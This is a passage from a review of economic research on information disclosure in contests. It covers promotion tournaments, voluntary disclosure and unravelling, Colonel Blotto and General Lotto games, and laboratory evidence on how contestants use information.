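Legal duties support only some of the policies in this literature. The disclosure laws cited in Zhang and Zhou's *Information Disclosure in Contests* do not help a firm with an A at 1, which would need a law requiring it to withhold information, such as a confidentiality rule for personnel files. Standing information systems may be a better example of commitment inside firms, because a manager would find it hard to switch one off for a single promotion where disclosure was inconvenient. Deng, Fang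 and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Management in Tournaments*, report that the drug company Eli Lilly lets employees see their rankings in its succession planning, and that lecturers at the National University of Singapore's business school can read their colleagues' student feedback.

### When B can prove its valuation

A firm that commits to silence cannot stop B from talking. Suppose B can prove its valuation, perhaps by showing A a rival job offer that B turned down. B's payoff in the lottery contest is (√v − √x)², where v is B's valuation and x is A's effort, so B always wants A to work less.

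With A at 1, a strong B gets 2.37 if A keeps its prior and 2.56 if A knows B is strong, so it shows its proof. A then concludes that a silent B is weak and raises its effort from 0.213 to 0.25. The weak B cannot prevent this, and its payoff falls from 0.29 to 0.25. Economists call this unravelling, and *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces it to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Unravelling leaves the firm with a total effort of 0.650, the least that any truthful public policy produces in this example.

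Unravelling can fail if disclosure is costly. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full revelation remains an equilibrium as long as nobody does worse by disclosing than by being taken to have the worst information. A strong B whom A mistakes for a weak one gets 2.25, so full revelation remains an equilibrium at any cost up to 0.31. But if the cost is above 0.19, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody discloses, because a strong B then prefers to leave A with its prior. Between 0.19 and 0.31 both equilibria exist, and which one occurs depends on what A expects.

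Unravelling can also fail if some candidates have no proof of their valuation and cannot show that they have none. If only half of strong candidates could prove their valuation, A would put the chance that a silent B is weak at two-thirds. Total effort would be 0.676, about midway between its levels under silence and full disclosure. According to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), complete unravelling also requires a listener who responds to every small change in belief. A candidate who can adjust its overtime in small steps responds this way, but one who can only accept or refuse a training course may not.

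### Who discloses first and who gains

Which type of B discloses first depends on A's valuation. When A's valuation is 3, A works harder against a strong B than against a weak one, so now the weak B discloses, and A infers from silence that B is strong.

| Silence → full disclosure | A at 1 | A at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who discloses first | Strong B | Weak B |
| A's expected payoff | 0.133 → 0.145 | 1.148 → 1.119 |
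| B's expected payoff, before it knows its valuation | 1.328 → 1.405 | 0.765 → 0.684 |
| Expected total effort | 0.692 → 0.650 | 1.174 → 1.232 |

Unravelling helps both candidates when A's valuation is 1 and hurts both when it is 3. In the second case, B would like to promise in advance to disclose nothing, but would want to break that promise if its own valuation turned out to be 1.

*Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests* (Ewerhart and Lareida, 2024) extends the argument to contests in which luck affects who wins and both players have private information about their valuations, costs or ability. It proves that full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome if the contest is uniformly asymmetric, meaning that one player is the favourite whatever the private information turns out to be.

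The weakest type of underdog and the strongest type of favourite are the first to disclose their valuations. The underdog discloses to make the favourite exert less effort. A favourite with a valuation of 4, for instance, exerts effort of 0.64 against a rival whose valuation it knows to be 1, and 0.89 if that valuation is 2. The favourite discloses to discourage the underdog. An underdog with a valuation of 1 exerts effort of 0.16 against a favourite whose valuation it knows to be 4, but only 0.09 if that valuation is 9. Once these types have disclosed, the next weakest underdog and the next strongest favourite have the same reason to do so, and so on.

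Ewerhart and Lareida show that the result still holds if the players' types are correlated, if they disclose one after the other, or if they can prove only that their type lies within a range. When only one player has private information, as in the promotion example, the contest doesn't have to be uniformly asymmetric. The result may fail if both players have private information and could be of similar strength, because neither knows in advance whether a disclosure will discourage the other or make it try harder. The result also requires that players can prove what they disclose. If B can only claim to be strong, A ignores the claim, even if a trustworthy third party passes it on.

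The 2018 version, *Voluntary disclosure in unfair contests* (Ewerhart and Grünseis, 2018), adds the result that unravelling can leave both players worse off on average than if neither could disclose, as happens with A at 3. The player who discloses may also provoke the reaction they hoped to avoid, which Ewerhart and Grünseis call dominant or defiant behaviour.

### Agreements to share information

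In an all-pay auction, players have much less reason to disclose their valuations. In the promotion example where A's valuation is 1, a strong B earns 3 whether or not A knows B's valuation, because B can always win by exerting effort of 1. A weak B earns 0.375 if A is unsure and nothing if A knows. The firm would like A to learn B's valuation, but B has no reason to disclose it.

Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information Sharing in Contests*, study two firms that decide whether to share their valuations before they learn them. If each firm decides alone, it does strictly better by not sharing, whatever the other does. If the valuations are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each firm's expected profit is as follows.

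| | The rival shares | The rival does not share |
|---|---|---|
| The firm shares | 0.167 | 0.110 |
| The firm does not share | 0.227 | 0.167 |

A firm whose valuation is public profits only to the extent that weak rivals give up. If its valuation is 1, the highest possible, rivals below 0.37 give up and its expected profit is 0.37. That profit would be 0.50 if both valuations were secret. Even the strongest firm therefore prefers secrecy, so unravelling never starts.

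The firms may, but need not, agree to share on condition that both do, because their profits are the same whether both share or neither does, as the table shows. An agreement would, however, reduce total effort from 0.333 to 0.278. Kovenock and colleagues conclude that if the firms' effort has wider benefits, as research often does, banning such agreements would help everyone else without hurting the firms. The argument for a ban is weaker if the firms' valuations are positively correlated, because Chen, Serena and Wang found that disclosure then raises the players' payoffs.

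All of this changes if the prize is worth the same to both firms and each has only part of the information about its value. If the firms shared their information, they would know they were evenly matched and would compete away all their profit. They therefore never agree to share, even though sharing would raise total effort. A principal who wants effort should require them to share in this case and forbid sharing when valuations are private and independent.

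### Showing off when there is no proof

B may have no proof of its valuation but still be able to impress A, for example by giving a dazzling presentation that has no bearing on the promotion. *Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2022) analyses a newcomer who can do this before a lottery contest against an incumbent of known ability. An able newcomer finds both a given display and a given amount of effort easier than a weak one does.

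In the promotion example with A at 1, both types of B want A to think that B is strong. If a weak B could pass for a strong one, its payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.36. The strong B therefore puts on a display as burdensome as 0.11 units of effort, which is just enough to cancel what a weak B would gain by imitating it. After subtracting that burden, the strong B's payoff is 2.45, still more than the 2.37 it would get if A stayed uncertain.

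With A at 3, both types of B want to look weak. The weak B cannot reveal its weakness with an expensive display, because the strong B would gain more from copying it and could do so at less cost. Neither type shows off, so A learns nothing. Proof would lead to a different result here, since a weak B that could prove its type would disclose it.

Denter and colleagues call this the "Law of Exceptionalism": a newcomer must be much better than the incumbent to gain from showing off. They imagine a mystery entrant at a high-school swimming meet. If the entrant is Mark Spitz, an Olympic champion long past his prime, he should keep his name secret, because the others would train harder if they knew. If it is Michael Phelps, he should leak his name, because the others would give up. When the newcomer can have many levels of ability, only those above a threshold show off.

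The incumbent also gains when an exceptional newcomer shows off, by no longer wasting effort on a contest that the newcomer will probably win. The principal gets less total effort, and Denter and colleagues suggest that this may be why many cultures disapprove of showing off. But with A at 1, such a norm lowers a strong B's chance of promotion from 80% to 77%, so a company that mainly wants to pick the best person should let people show off. Discouraging it can also lower effort if newcomers are often overconfident, because they learn from a failed attempt to impress that they will have to work. The explanation fits the model, but Denter and colleagues do not test whether the norms arose for this reason.

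### Candidates who misjudge their rivals

In the models so far, A starts with the correct odds that B is strong. Deng and colleagues let A be wrong about those odds. The manager knows the true odds, and A knows that the manager disagrees, but neither changes their belief. Deng and colleagues expect the staff of a start-up to overestimate an executive hired from the industry's leading firm, and the staff of a fast-growing company to underestimate newcomers because they credit the growth to their own ability.

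Let μ be the true probability that B is strong and μ̃ the probability that A assigns to it. A's effort depends only on μ̃, while μ determines how often the firm really faces each type of B. With valuations of 1 and 4,

Expected total effort = (1 − μ + 2μ) × √x(μ̃)

where x(μ̃) is the effort that A chooses given its belief. The following figures are for a B who is in fact equally likely to be weak or strong.

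| What A believes | Total effort, A at 1 | Total effort, A at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance that B is strong (overconfident) | 0.724 | 1.145 |
| 50% (correct) | 0.692 | 1.174 |
| 75% (underconfident) | 0.652 | 1.216 |
| B's actual valuation, after full disclosure | 0.650 | 1.232 |

Correcting A's mistake therefore lowers total effort in two cases. If A's valuation is below the geometric mean and A underestimates B, the correction discourages A. If A's valuation is above the geometric mean and A overestimates B, the correction lets A slack off. In the extreme case, an A with a valuation of 1 who is already certain that B is weak produces the same 0.750 as an A who believes the firm's false report, without the firm having to lie.

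Disclosing B's valuation now removes A's uncertainty, which Deng and colleagues call the information effect, and corrects A's error, which they call the morale effect. If A is overconfident, both effects work in the same direction and Zhang and Zhou's geometric-mean rule still holds. If A is underconfident, the effects conflict, and a large enough error reverses the rule. In the example, the firm should disclose B's valuation if A's valuation is 1 and A puts the chance of a strong B above 76%. It should not disclose if A's valuation is 3 and A puts that chance above 82%.

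Deng and colleagues also let the firm design the evaluation freely, and again find that the best one reveals either everything or nothing. But to choose between them, the firm has to know what A believes. Broad attempts to manage A's confidence are also risky. In *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024) find that a player with either low or high confidence works less than its rival, while one with intermediate confidence works more.

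## Revealing budgets, plans and prize values across several contests

Candidates for promotion compete for one prize and choose how much effort to spend. In other contests, rivals divide a fixed budget among several prizes, as when two firms allocate their sales staff's hours among the same clients. Unused hours are lost, so a firm has no reason to hold any back, and information affects which firm wins each client but not total effort. In most research on these contests, the principal is one of the players and decides what its opponent sees.

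### The Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players simultaneously divide their budgets among several prizes, and whoever sends more to a prize wins it. Paarporn and Marden's (2026) survey, *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the game to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921. Players usually have to randomise, because an opponent who knew their plan could send slightly more wherever that was worthwhile. Nobody has yet solved the game for all combinations of unequal budgets and prize values.

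Researchers therefore often use the General Lotto game, in which the budget binds only on average. A player may sometimes send out more than it has, as long as its expected spending stays within its budget. If the weaker player has budget X, the stronger has budget Y, and the prizes are worth φ in total, then

Weaker player's expected winnings = φX/(2Y)

With budgets of 1 and 2, the weaker firm expects to win a quarter of the total value and the stronger firm the rest, however many clients there are and whatever each is worth. The stronger firm spends a random amount on each client, between zero and a ceiling proportional to the client's value. The weaker firm spends nothing on a given client half the time and otherwise picks an amount from the same range. Bidders in an all-pay auction with known, unequal valuations behave the same way.

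The Lotto game's softer budget helps the weaker player. Suppose two firms with budgets of 0.4 and 1 compete for two equally valuable clients. In the Blotto game, the stronger firm can send 0.5 to each client and win both. In the Lotto game, the weaker firm still expects to win 20% of the total value. The difference matters less when there are many prizes. With ten equal prizes, the two games give the same payoffs if the weaker player has at least a fifth of the stronger player's budget.

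### What it is worth to know the prize values

Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games*, study a weaker player who knows what each prize is worth and an opponent who knows only the probabilities of the possible values. In their main Lotto example, each of three prizes is equally likely to be the most valuable.

Suppose the big client is worth 4 and the other two are worth 1 each. Only the smaller firm knows which client is the big one, and the larger firm knows that its rival has this information. The smaller firm's expected share of the total value is as follows.

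| Smaller firm's budget, relative to its rival's | Neither firm knows | Smaller firm knows | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 33% | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 58% | 0.289 | 0.500 | 0.211 |
| 80% | 0.400 | 0.596 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.167 |

The larger firm has to spread its budget evenly over the three clients. An informed firm with a very small budget spends all of it on the big client, where it faces only a third of its rival's budget. In this range, each extra unit of budget makes its knowledge more valuable. Once its budget exceeds a third of its rival's, it outspends the rival at the big client, and further spending there brings in less. It then starts competing for the small clients too, where its knowledge is less useful.

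Let γ be the ratio of the budgets and a the value of a small client relative to the big one. The results in the paper imply that the gain in share is (1 − a)/(2 + 4a) multiplied by

- 2γ, if γ is at most 1/3
- 2 − γ − 1/(3γ), if γ is between 1/3 and 1

The gain is therefore largest when the informed firm has about 58% of its rival's budget, whatever the clients are worth. It shrinks to nothing as the clients become equally valuable. (The published formula for γ above 2/3 is missing a square, which these figures restore.)

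Paarporn and colleagues also ask how much of its budget a player would give up to learn the values. In this example, a firm with up to two-thirds of its rival's budget would give up half of its own, and a firm with an equal budget would give up 42%.

With two prizes and hard budgets, the weaker player still gains from learning the prizes' values, but its share of the total value stays below half. For example, if one client is worth 0.8 and the other 0.2, a firm with 60% of its rival's budget raises its share from 0.25 to 0.40 by learning which client is worth more.

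Here only the information changes. The information cannot hurt the firm that receives it, because the total value of the prizes is fixed and one firm's gain is the other's loss. The informed firm can ignore what it learned and still guarantee itself the same share as before, however its rival responds.

### Signalling a budget before the opponent buys resources

In Paarporn and Brown (2022), in *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games*, the secret is a player's own budget. The game has three stages:

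1. The player commits to a noisy signal about its budget, which is either high or low. It then learns its budget, and the opponent sees the resulting message.
2. The opponent decides how many resources to buy, at a fixed cost per unit. The amount becomes public.
3. The two play a General Lotto game.

This is a persuasion problem like Kamenica and Gentzkow's, except that the sender then competes against the receiver. The signal can change the budget the opponent brings to the contest, even though it leaves the rules unchanged.

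Suppose an established firm has a budget of 1.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and the clients are worth 1 in total. An entrant can hire staff at a cost of c = 0.45 per unit. If the entrant expects the established firm's budget to be Ā, it does best to hire √(Ā/(2c)) when c is below 1/(2Ā), and nobody otherwise. Here it stays out if it expects a budget of at least 1.11. If it expects slightly less, it hires enough to win about half the value, so a small change in its beliefs can double the established firm's winnings.

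The best signal exploits this jump. The established firm always announces "high" when its budget is high, and also does so 2/7 of the time when it is low. After "high", the entrant puts the chance of a high budget at 7/9 and expects a budget of exactly 1.11. Hiring would only break even, so it stays out. (To give the entrant a strict reason to do so, the firm could say "high" slightly less often when its budget is low.)

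| What the established firm does | Its expected winnings | Entrant's payoff after hiring costs |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.474 | 0.051 |
| Discloses its budget | 0.712 | 0.076 |
| Uses the best signal | 0.794 | 0.054 |

The entrant also does slightly better than it would if nothing were revealed. The established firm's extra winnings come from clients that would have cost the entrant nearly as much to win as they were worth.

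When the low budget is at least half the high one, signalling helps if and only if

φ/(2 × high budget) ≤ c < φ/(2 × average budget)

In the example, c must be at least 0.417 and below 0.5. At a lower cost, the entrant would hire even against a firm it knew to be strong, and the established firm should say nothing. At a higher cost, the entrant stays out without any message. If p is the prior probability of a high budget, the best signal says "high" about a low budget with probability

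q = p/(1 − p) × (2c × high budget − φ)/(φ − 2c × low budget)

The gain is largest just below the upper limit. At c = 0.499, the signal raises the established firm's winnings from 0.50 to 0.99.

Paarporn and Brown consider only signals that are always "high" when the budget is high, though their computations suggest that other signals do no better. The concave closure confirms this in the example with c = 0.45. The established firm's payoff rises slowly with the entrant's belief that the budget is high, then jumps to 1, so the closure is a straight line from the point where the entrant is certain the budget is low to the top of the jump.

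If the low budget is less than half the high one, the entrant may hire just enough to compete with a weak firm and give up against a strong one. Disclosing the budget can then hurt the established firm even when a partly informative signal helps it. Suppose the budget is 1.2 with probability 30% and 0.4 otherwise, and c is 0.7. The established firm wins 0.613 if it reveals nothing, 0.562 if it discloses its budget and 0.801 with the best signal.

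All of these results require commitment. Without it, the established firm's winnings in the example with budgets of 1.2 and 0.8 would fall back to 0.474, or to 0.712 if the firm could prove its budget.

Concealment can also help when someone else sets the budgets. In *Incomplete and Asymmetric Information in General Lotto Games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues analyse a commander who assigns resources to two subordinates, each facing a separate opponent. If the commander randomises the assignments and the opponents know only the odds, the commander's payoff can be up to four times the payoff from the best fixed assignment. The commander both changes the game by setting the budgets and controls information by keeping the outcome secret.

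### Announcing part of a plan to a single opponent

A player can also reveal where it will send its resources. In *When showing your hand pays off*, Chandan, Paarporn and Marden (2020) let one player publicly commit resources to a prize before the main contest. The opponent can match the commitment and win that prize, or withdraw and lose it. The two then use their remaining resources in a General Lotto game for the other prizes.

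The weaker player never gains from such an announcement. For example, if two firms have budgets of 1 and 1.5, the weaker firm gets a third of the total value when it announces nothing. If it commits half its budget to a client worth 20% of the total, the stronger firm matches it, and the weaker firm's share falls to 0.20. If it commits the same amount to a client worth only 5%, the stronger firm withdraws from that client, but the weaker firm has spent too much on a small client and gets only 0.21.

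*Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a stronger player can gain by announcing a commitment to one prize. Suppose one client is worth 80% of the total, and a firm with a budget of 1.5 publicly commits slightly more than 1 to it. Its rival, with a budget of 1, cannot match that and stops competing for that client. The stronger firm then has about 0.5 left to compete for the other client, and its share of the total value rises from 0.667 to 0.85. With these budgets, the announcement helps only if the client is worth more than 5/9 of the total. If the stronger firm has at least twice its rival's budget, the client's share of the total must exceed the ratio of the rival's budget to the stronger firm's.

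Chandan and colleagues point out that the stronger firm gains because its commitment removes some of the weaker firm's options. Revealing the plan alone would not help in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the opponent could ignore the news and play as before. Ordinarily, the weaker firm could send more than 1 to the big client some of the time, as long as it stayed within its budget on average. After the announcement it can no longer do so. If it could, it might match the commitment nine times in ten, and the stronger firm's share would fall to about 0.26.

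The survey describes a version in which a player publicly places some of its resources in advance and can add to them later, while the opponent can still outbid the total at any prize. Resources placed in advance are worth less per unit than those held in reserve. When the two players have equal budgets, a player who keeps everything in reserve expects to win half the prizes' total value. One who places half its budget in advance, in proportion to the prizes' values, expects 0.464 of the total. One who places everything in advance expects nothing, because the opponent can outbid it everywhere.

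A weaker player can gain from a take-it-or-leave-it commitment if the two sides value the prizes differently. It can commit resources to the prize it wants most, and the opponent, who cares more about another prize, may withdraw. Paarporn and colleagues analyse a two-prize case where the original game can have several equilibria. A commitment improves on the second-best equilibrium by up to 20%, but usually on the best one by no more than about 1%, so its main use is to avoid a bad equilibrium.

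### Giving up budget or prizes

Against a single opponent, a player doesn't gain by cutting its own budget or giving up a prize. Its share of the total value depends only on the two budgets and rises with its own. For example, a firm with half its rival's budget expects 25% of the value at stake, so conceding a client worth 0.2 out of 1 reduces its expected winnings from 0.25 to 0.20. Chandan, Paarporn and colleagues (2022) prove both results in *The Art of Concession in General Lotto Games*, then ask what changes when two players face a common adversary.

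Suppose a national firm competes with a northern firm for clients worth 1.2 and with a southern firm for clients worth 1. Each firm has a budget of 1. The national firm first divides its budget between the regions, then plays a Lotto game in each. It puts its whole budget in the north, where each unit brings in more, so the southern firm wins all the southern clients unopposed.

If the northern firm publicly gives up clients worth slightly more than 0.2, the south becomes the better target, and the national firm moves its whole budget there.

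| What the northern firm does | Northern firm | Southern firm | National firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Concedes clients worth just over 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Concedes them, but the national firm learns too late to redivide its budget | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Publicly discards a quarter of its budget | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

Conceding clients changes the game because the northern firm actually gives them up. The northern firm profits only because the national firm knows about the concession before dividing its budget. The southern firm has no say in the concession and loses half its winnings.

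Discarding budget has the opposite effect on the national firm. The northern clients are still worth as much but are less well defended, so the firm gains even more by attacking them. Chandan and colleagues prove that a player never gains by cutting its own budget, even with a common adversary.

A concession has to be large enough to redirect the adversary but small enough to be worth making. With these budgets, conceding helps the northern firm only if the northern clients are worth less than 2 in total. If they were worth 2.5, the firm would have to give up more than 1.5 and keep less than 1, but it could expect 1.25 by competing for all of them. The firm also needs a client of about the right size to give up.

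An announced commitment can work in the same way. In the extreme case, a firm commits nothing to a client and lets the adversary win it unopposed. Chandan and colleagues find cases in which a player with a smaller budget than the common adversary gains from committing resources to a prize, although it never gains from this when it faces that adversary alone.

### Giving budget to an ally

Two players facing the same adversary may both gain if one gives part of its budget to the other. In *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026) credit this result to Kovenock and Roberson. In one of their examples, a northern firm and a southern firm each compete with a national firm for clients in their region. The northern clients are worth 12 and the southern ones 10. The northern firm has a budget of 0.4, the southern firm 1.2 and the national firm 1.

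If the southern firm gives 0.2 of its budget to the northern firm, the northern firm's winnings rise from 3.16 to 4.24, and the southern firm's rise from 9.00 to 9.24. The national firm, which already spends most of its budget in the north, now needs more resources to compete there and moves some from the south. The southern firm gains only if the national firm knows about the transfer before dividing its budget. If the national firm learned of it afterward, the southern firm's winnings would fall to 8.79.

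The allies may have only an estimate of the adversary's budget. Hakobyan and colleagues work out when some transfer is sure to benefit both allies even if that estimate is off by a given percentage in either direction. In this example, it can be off by up to about 24%. If the national firm's budget were below 0.76, it would send everything north, and the southern firm would win all its clients without giving anything away, so a transfer could not improve its result. Other combinations of budgets and values allow larger errors, and for any error below 100%, there are combinations in which some transfer is sure to benefit both allies.

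## Laboratory evidence on what contestants do with information

The theory assumes that contestants update their beliefs by Bayes' rule when they receive a message, expect their rivals to do the same, and choose equilibrium efforts. Contest experiments mostly test the third assumption. Persuasion experiments test the first, but usually with a single listener who has no rival. There is little evidence on the second.

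Experimenters have also given contestants different kinds of information, including the players' valuations, the number of rivals, and what the rivals have done so far. Only experiments on valuations or costs show directly how people respond to learning that a rival is strong or weak. The others mainly help show whether people play the equilibrium.

### Known and private valuations

Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista, in *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, ran lottery contests in which one player invests first and the other sees that investment before investing. Their 176 subjects played 30 rounds each. In one treatment, the prize was worth 500 points to everyone. In the other two, each player's valuation was a random number between 100 and 900, which the rival knew in one treatment but not in the other. Total investment is the sum of the two players' average investments over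 the last 15 rounds.

| Valuations | Predicted total effort | Observed total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and public | 250 | 459 |
| Different and public | 228 | 451 |
| Different and private | 232 | 439 |

Subjects spent almost twice the predicted amount in every treatment. The theory predicted that making valuations private would raise total effort by 2%, but observed effort fell by 3%. Both changes are small, so the result is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it. The standard errors of the players' average investments are 9% to 13% of those averages, so an experiment of this size could not reliably detect the 6% that the firm gains by staying silent in the lottery version of the promotion example.

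The individual choices raise a more serious problem. When valuations are public, a first mover with a valuation of 500 should invest 208 against a rival at 300 and only 69 against a rival at 900. Brookins and colleagues find that first movers invested about half of their own valuation on average. If people follow that rule of thumb whatever they know about the rival, disclosing the rival's valuation will not change their effort. The rule may not apply when both players move at once, since March and Sahm's subjects did invest less against a stronger opponent in such contests.

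Second movers faced an easier problem, since they needed to know only their own valuation and the investment they had just seen, but they still overspent. With equal valuations, first movers invested 251 on average. The best reply to 251 is 103, but second movers invested 208. Mistaken beliefs about the rival therefore can't fully explain overspending. Many second movers either dropped out or invested the same as the first mover or slightly more.

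Players overspent less with practice. In the first 15 rounds, two players competing for a prize worth 500 spent 806 between them. Candidates for a senior post get little practice, so the early rounds may be the better guide to how they compete for a promotion.

Overspending is also common in all-pay auctions. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* compares prizes with private values, prizes worth the same to everyone, and a mixture of the two. Average spending exceeds the equilibrium in all three cases, and many choices are very low or very high. When the prize has a common component, people often spend more than it is worth on average to those who win it, possibly because they overlook that a winner's rival probably had worse news about the prize.

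Contestants seem to benefit from having information. In his dissertation, Rentschler studied prizes of common but uncertain value and found that a better-informed contestant earned an information rent in both all-pay auctions and lottery contests, as theory predicts.

### The number of entrants

A principal may know how many people have entered a contest and can decide whether to announce the number. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, tested the effect of announcing it with 216 subjects in groups of six. Each subject could enter a lottery contest with a prize of 120 points or stay out for a sure payment of 6 or 48 points. In half of the groups, entrants learned how many others had entered before deciding how much to invest.

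In theory the announcement makes no difference to average effort when each unit of effort costs the same, as it did in the experiment. An entrant who doesn't know the number of rivals invests the average of what they would invest against each possible number. *When to disclose the number of contestants* (Jiao, Ke and Liu, 2022) shows that disclosing the number can raise total effort if each further unit costs less than the last, and concealing it can do so if each further unit costs more. The results are for the last 15 of the 40 main rounds, with total effort averaged over all subjects, including those who stayed out.

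| Payment for staying out | Number of entrants | Effort per entrant: predicted | Observed | Total effort per subject: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Disclosed | 19.9 | 35.4 | 15.4 | 20.3 |
| 6 | Concealed | 19.9 | 44.6 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| 48 | Disclosed | 20.5 | 45.7 | 4.8 | 17.1 |
| 48 | Concealed | 20.5 | 28.9 | 4.8 | 10.4 |

With the low payment, disclosure had no significant effect on total effort. With the high payment, it raised total effort by 64%.

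The difference comes from an entrant's chance of being alone. In equilibrium, an entrant faces no rivals 27% of the time when the sure payment is 48, and almost never when it is 6. Entrants who might be alone held back when they didn't know whether they had rivals. Those who knew they had rivals overspent by more than enough to offset the lone entrants, who could win without investing. Boosey and colleagues explain this by joy of winning, which makes victory worth more than the money, and regret at having given up the sure payment and then lost.

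In one extra round, they also paid subjects for accurate guesses about the others' behaviour. Subjects guessed fairly accurately how much other entrants would invest, but not how many would enter. This adds to the little evidence on whether contestants predict each other's behaviour correctly, but it doesn't show how they expect a rival to react to a message.

### Feedback on rivals' past efforts

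In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025), 180 subjects bid in two stages for a prize of 20 dirhams. The higher total bid won, and both players paid their bids. Under the four feedback policies, each player learned between the stages either the rival's exact bid, whether it was at least 5, whether it was at least 10, or only who was ahead. In equilibrium, total bids equal the value of the prize on average under every policy, so the principal's expected profit is zero.

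The average profit was between 7.0% and 8.7% of the prize's value under the four policies, and no two policies differed significantly. This is consistent with the prediction that all four would yield the same profit, but the profit level was not as predicted. The confidence intervals are also too wide to rule out a difference between policies of around 5% of the prize's value.

Feedback changed what players did in the second stage. In theory, a player who learns that the gap in first-stage bids is half the value of the prize should stop bidding half the time, whether ahead or behind. Goel and colleagues' estimates imply that a gap of this size made players who were behind about 30 percentage points more likely to stop than players who were level, but made almost no difference to players who were ahead. Among Brox and Goller's darts players and March and Sahm's subjects, the weaker side was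 also discouraged while the stronger side did not relax.

Feedback can also raise effort. *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* studies 60 repeated contests in which players split the prize in proportion to their spending. Telling players their rivals' choices and earnings, as well as their own, increased spending in the later rounds.

### What overspending does to comparisons between policies

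If people spent twice the equilibrium amount under every policy, the theory would still rank the policies correctly. The firm in the lottery version of the promotion example would get 1.38 from silence and 1.30 from disclosure, instead of 0.692 and 0.650. The ranking could change only if people overspent more under one policy than another, but a small difference would be enough. In the lottery version, an extra 6.5% of overspending under disclosure would cancel the advantage of silence. In the all-pay version, an extra 13% under silence would cancel the advantage of disclosure.

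Overspending was this uniform in some experiments but not in others. In the sequential contests, total effort was between 1.8 and 2.0 times the prediction in all three treatments, and the excess in the two-stage auctions was similar under all four policies. But in the entry experiment with the high payment for staying out, entrants spent 2.2 times the prediction when they knew the number of rivals and 1.4 times when they did not. That gap is much larger than most of the gains from information design in lottery contests. A principal can therefore rely on a predicted ranking more safely when contestants know they have a rival, as both candidates for the promotion do.

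Overspending can shrink the difference between silence and disclosure even when it doesn't change which one produces more effort. Suppose that winning gives each candidate extra satisfaction worth 1, and that both know this. A's valuation becomes 2, and B's becomes 2 or 5. Total effort rises to 1.239 under silence and 1.214 under disclosure. Silence's advantage falls from 6.5% to 2.1%, because adding the same amount to every valuation makes the valuations proportionally more alike.

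### How people read noisy signals

Contestants need little Bayesian updating under full disclosure or silence, but much more to interpret partly informative signals. The best evidence on how people read such signals comes from outside contests. Fréchette and colleagues tested their model of commitment with 384 subjects. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour of the ball drawn, and the sender earns $2 if the guess is red. With full commitment and no restriction on messages, the sender should say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. After hearing "red", the receiver thinks the two colours are equally likely and guesses red.

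Receivers understood commitment fairly well. When the sender could not revise the announced rule, receivers guessed red 40 percentage points more often if the message "red" implied at least a 50% chance of a red ball under that rule. When the rule applied only 20% of the time, the difference was 6 points.

Receivers were less good at applying Bayes' rule. In a simpler treatment with 70 subjects and two messages, receivers guessed red 57% of the time when red was the more likely colour and 11% when it was not. The wording of the messages also influenced them. When the evidence favoured red, they guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" but 38% if it was "blue". In theory, a message's meaning depends only on the rule for sending it, so a firm could swap the labels "strong" and "weak" without effect. These results suggest that it should choose labels that match what the messages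 imply.

Almost nine in ten receivers were consistent, in that more than 80% of their guesses fit a personal threshold, with the receiver guessing red when the probability exceeded it. Only a quarter had a threshold within five percentage points of what Bayes' rule would produce. Some needed much stronger evidence to guess red, and others needed much weaker evidence.

A sender facing such people should give clearer messages than would be optimal in theory. Fréchette and colleagues measure how informative a rule is by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian would make. The theoretical optimum is 0.50 with full commitment. Against the receivers in the experiment, the best rule had a correlation of about 0.60 when senders could say anything, and 0.75 when they could withhold the truth but not falsify it. A message that makes the two colours exactly equally likely fails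 to persuade many people. The optimal all-pay signal of Kuang and colleagues also relies on inducing an exact belief, so it too may need a margin for error, although in that setting the safer mistake is to reveal too little.

Senders also made mistakes. With full commitment, the theory predicts the same correlation whether or not information is verifiable, but the observed correlation was 0.77 with verifiable messages and 0.34 without. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", in which senders act as if they had no commitment power. When the announced rule applied 80% of the time and senders could say anything, about 30% of their choices amounted to saying "red" whatever the colour. A manager who could commit to a useful signal might likewise fail to recognise its value.

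### A test of the two-value rule

No contest experiment seems to have used an optimal signal. The two-value rule in Zhang and Zhou's *Information Disclosure in Contests* would be a good rule to test first, because the best policy switches between disclosure and no disclosure when A's valuation crosses the geometric mean of B's two possible valuations.

The valuations in the promotion example are too close together for a good test. Suppose instead that B's valuation is 1 or 16 with equal probability, so its geometric mean is 4, and that A's valuation is 1 in some groups and 5 in others. Predicted total effort is then as follows.

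| What A learns | A at 1 | A at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.020 | 2.137 |
| A signal that is right three-quarters of the time | 0.951 | 2.167 |
| B's valuation | 0.721 | 2.321 |

With A at 1, silence should produce 42% more effort than disclosure, a difference that an experiment of ordinary size could detect. With A at 5, disclosure should produce 9% more effort than silence, which would take a larger sample to detect. If A spent half of its valuation, as the first movers did in the sequential contests, disclosure would make no difference in either group.

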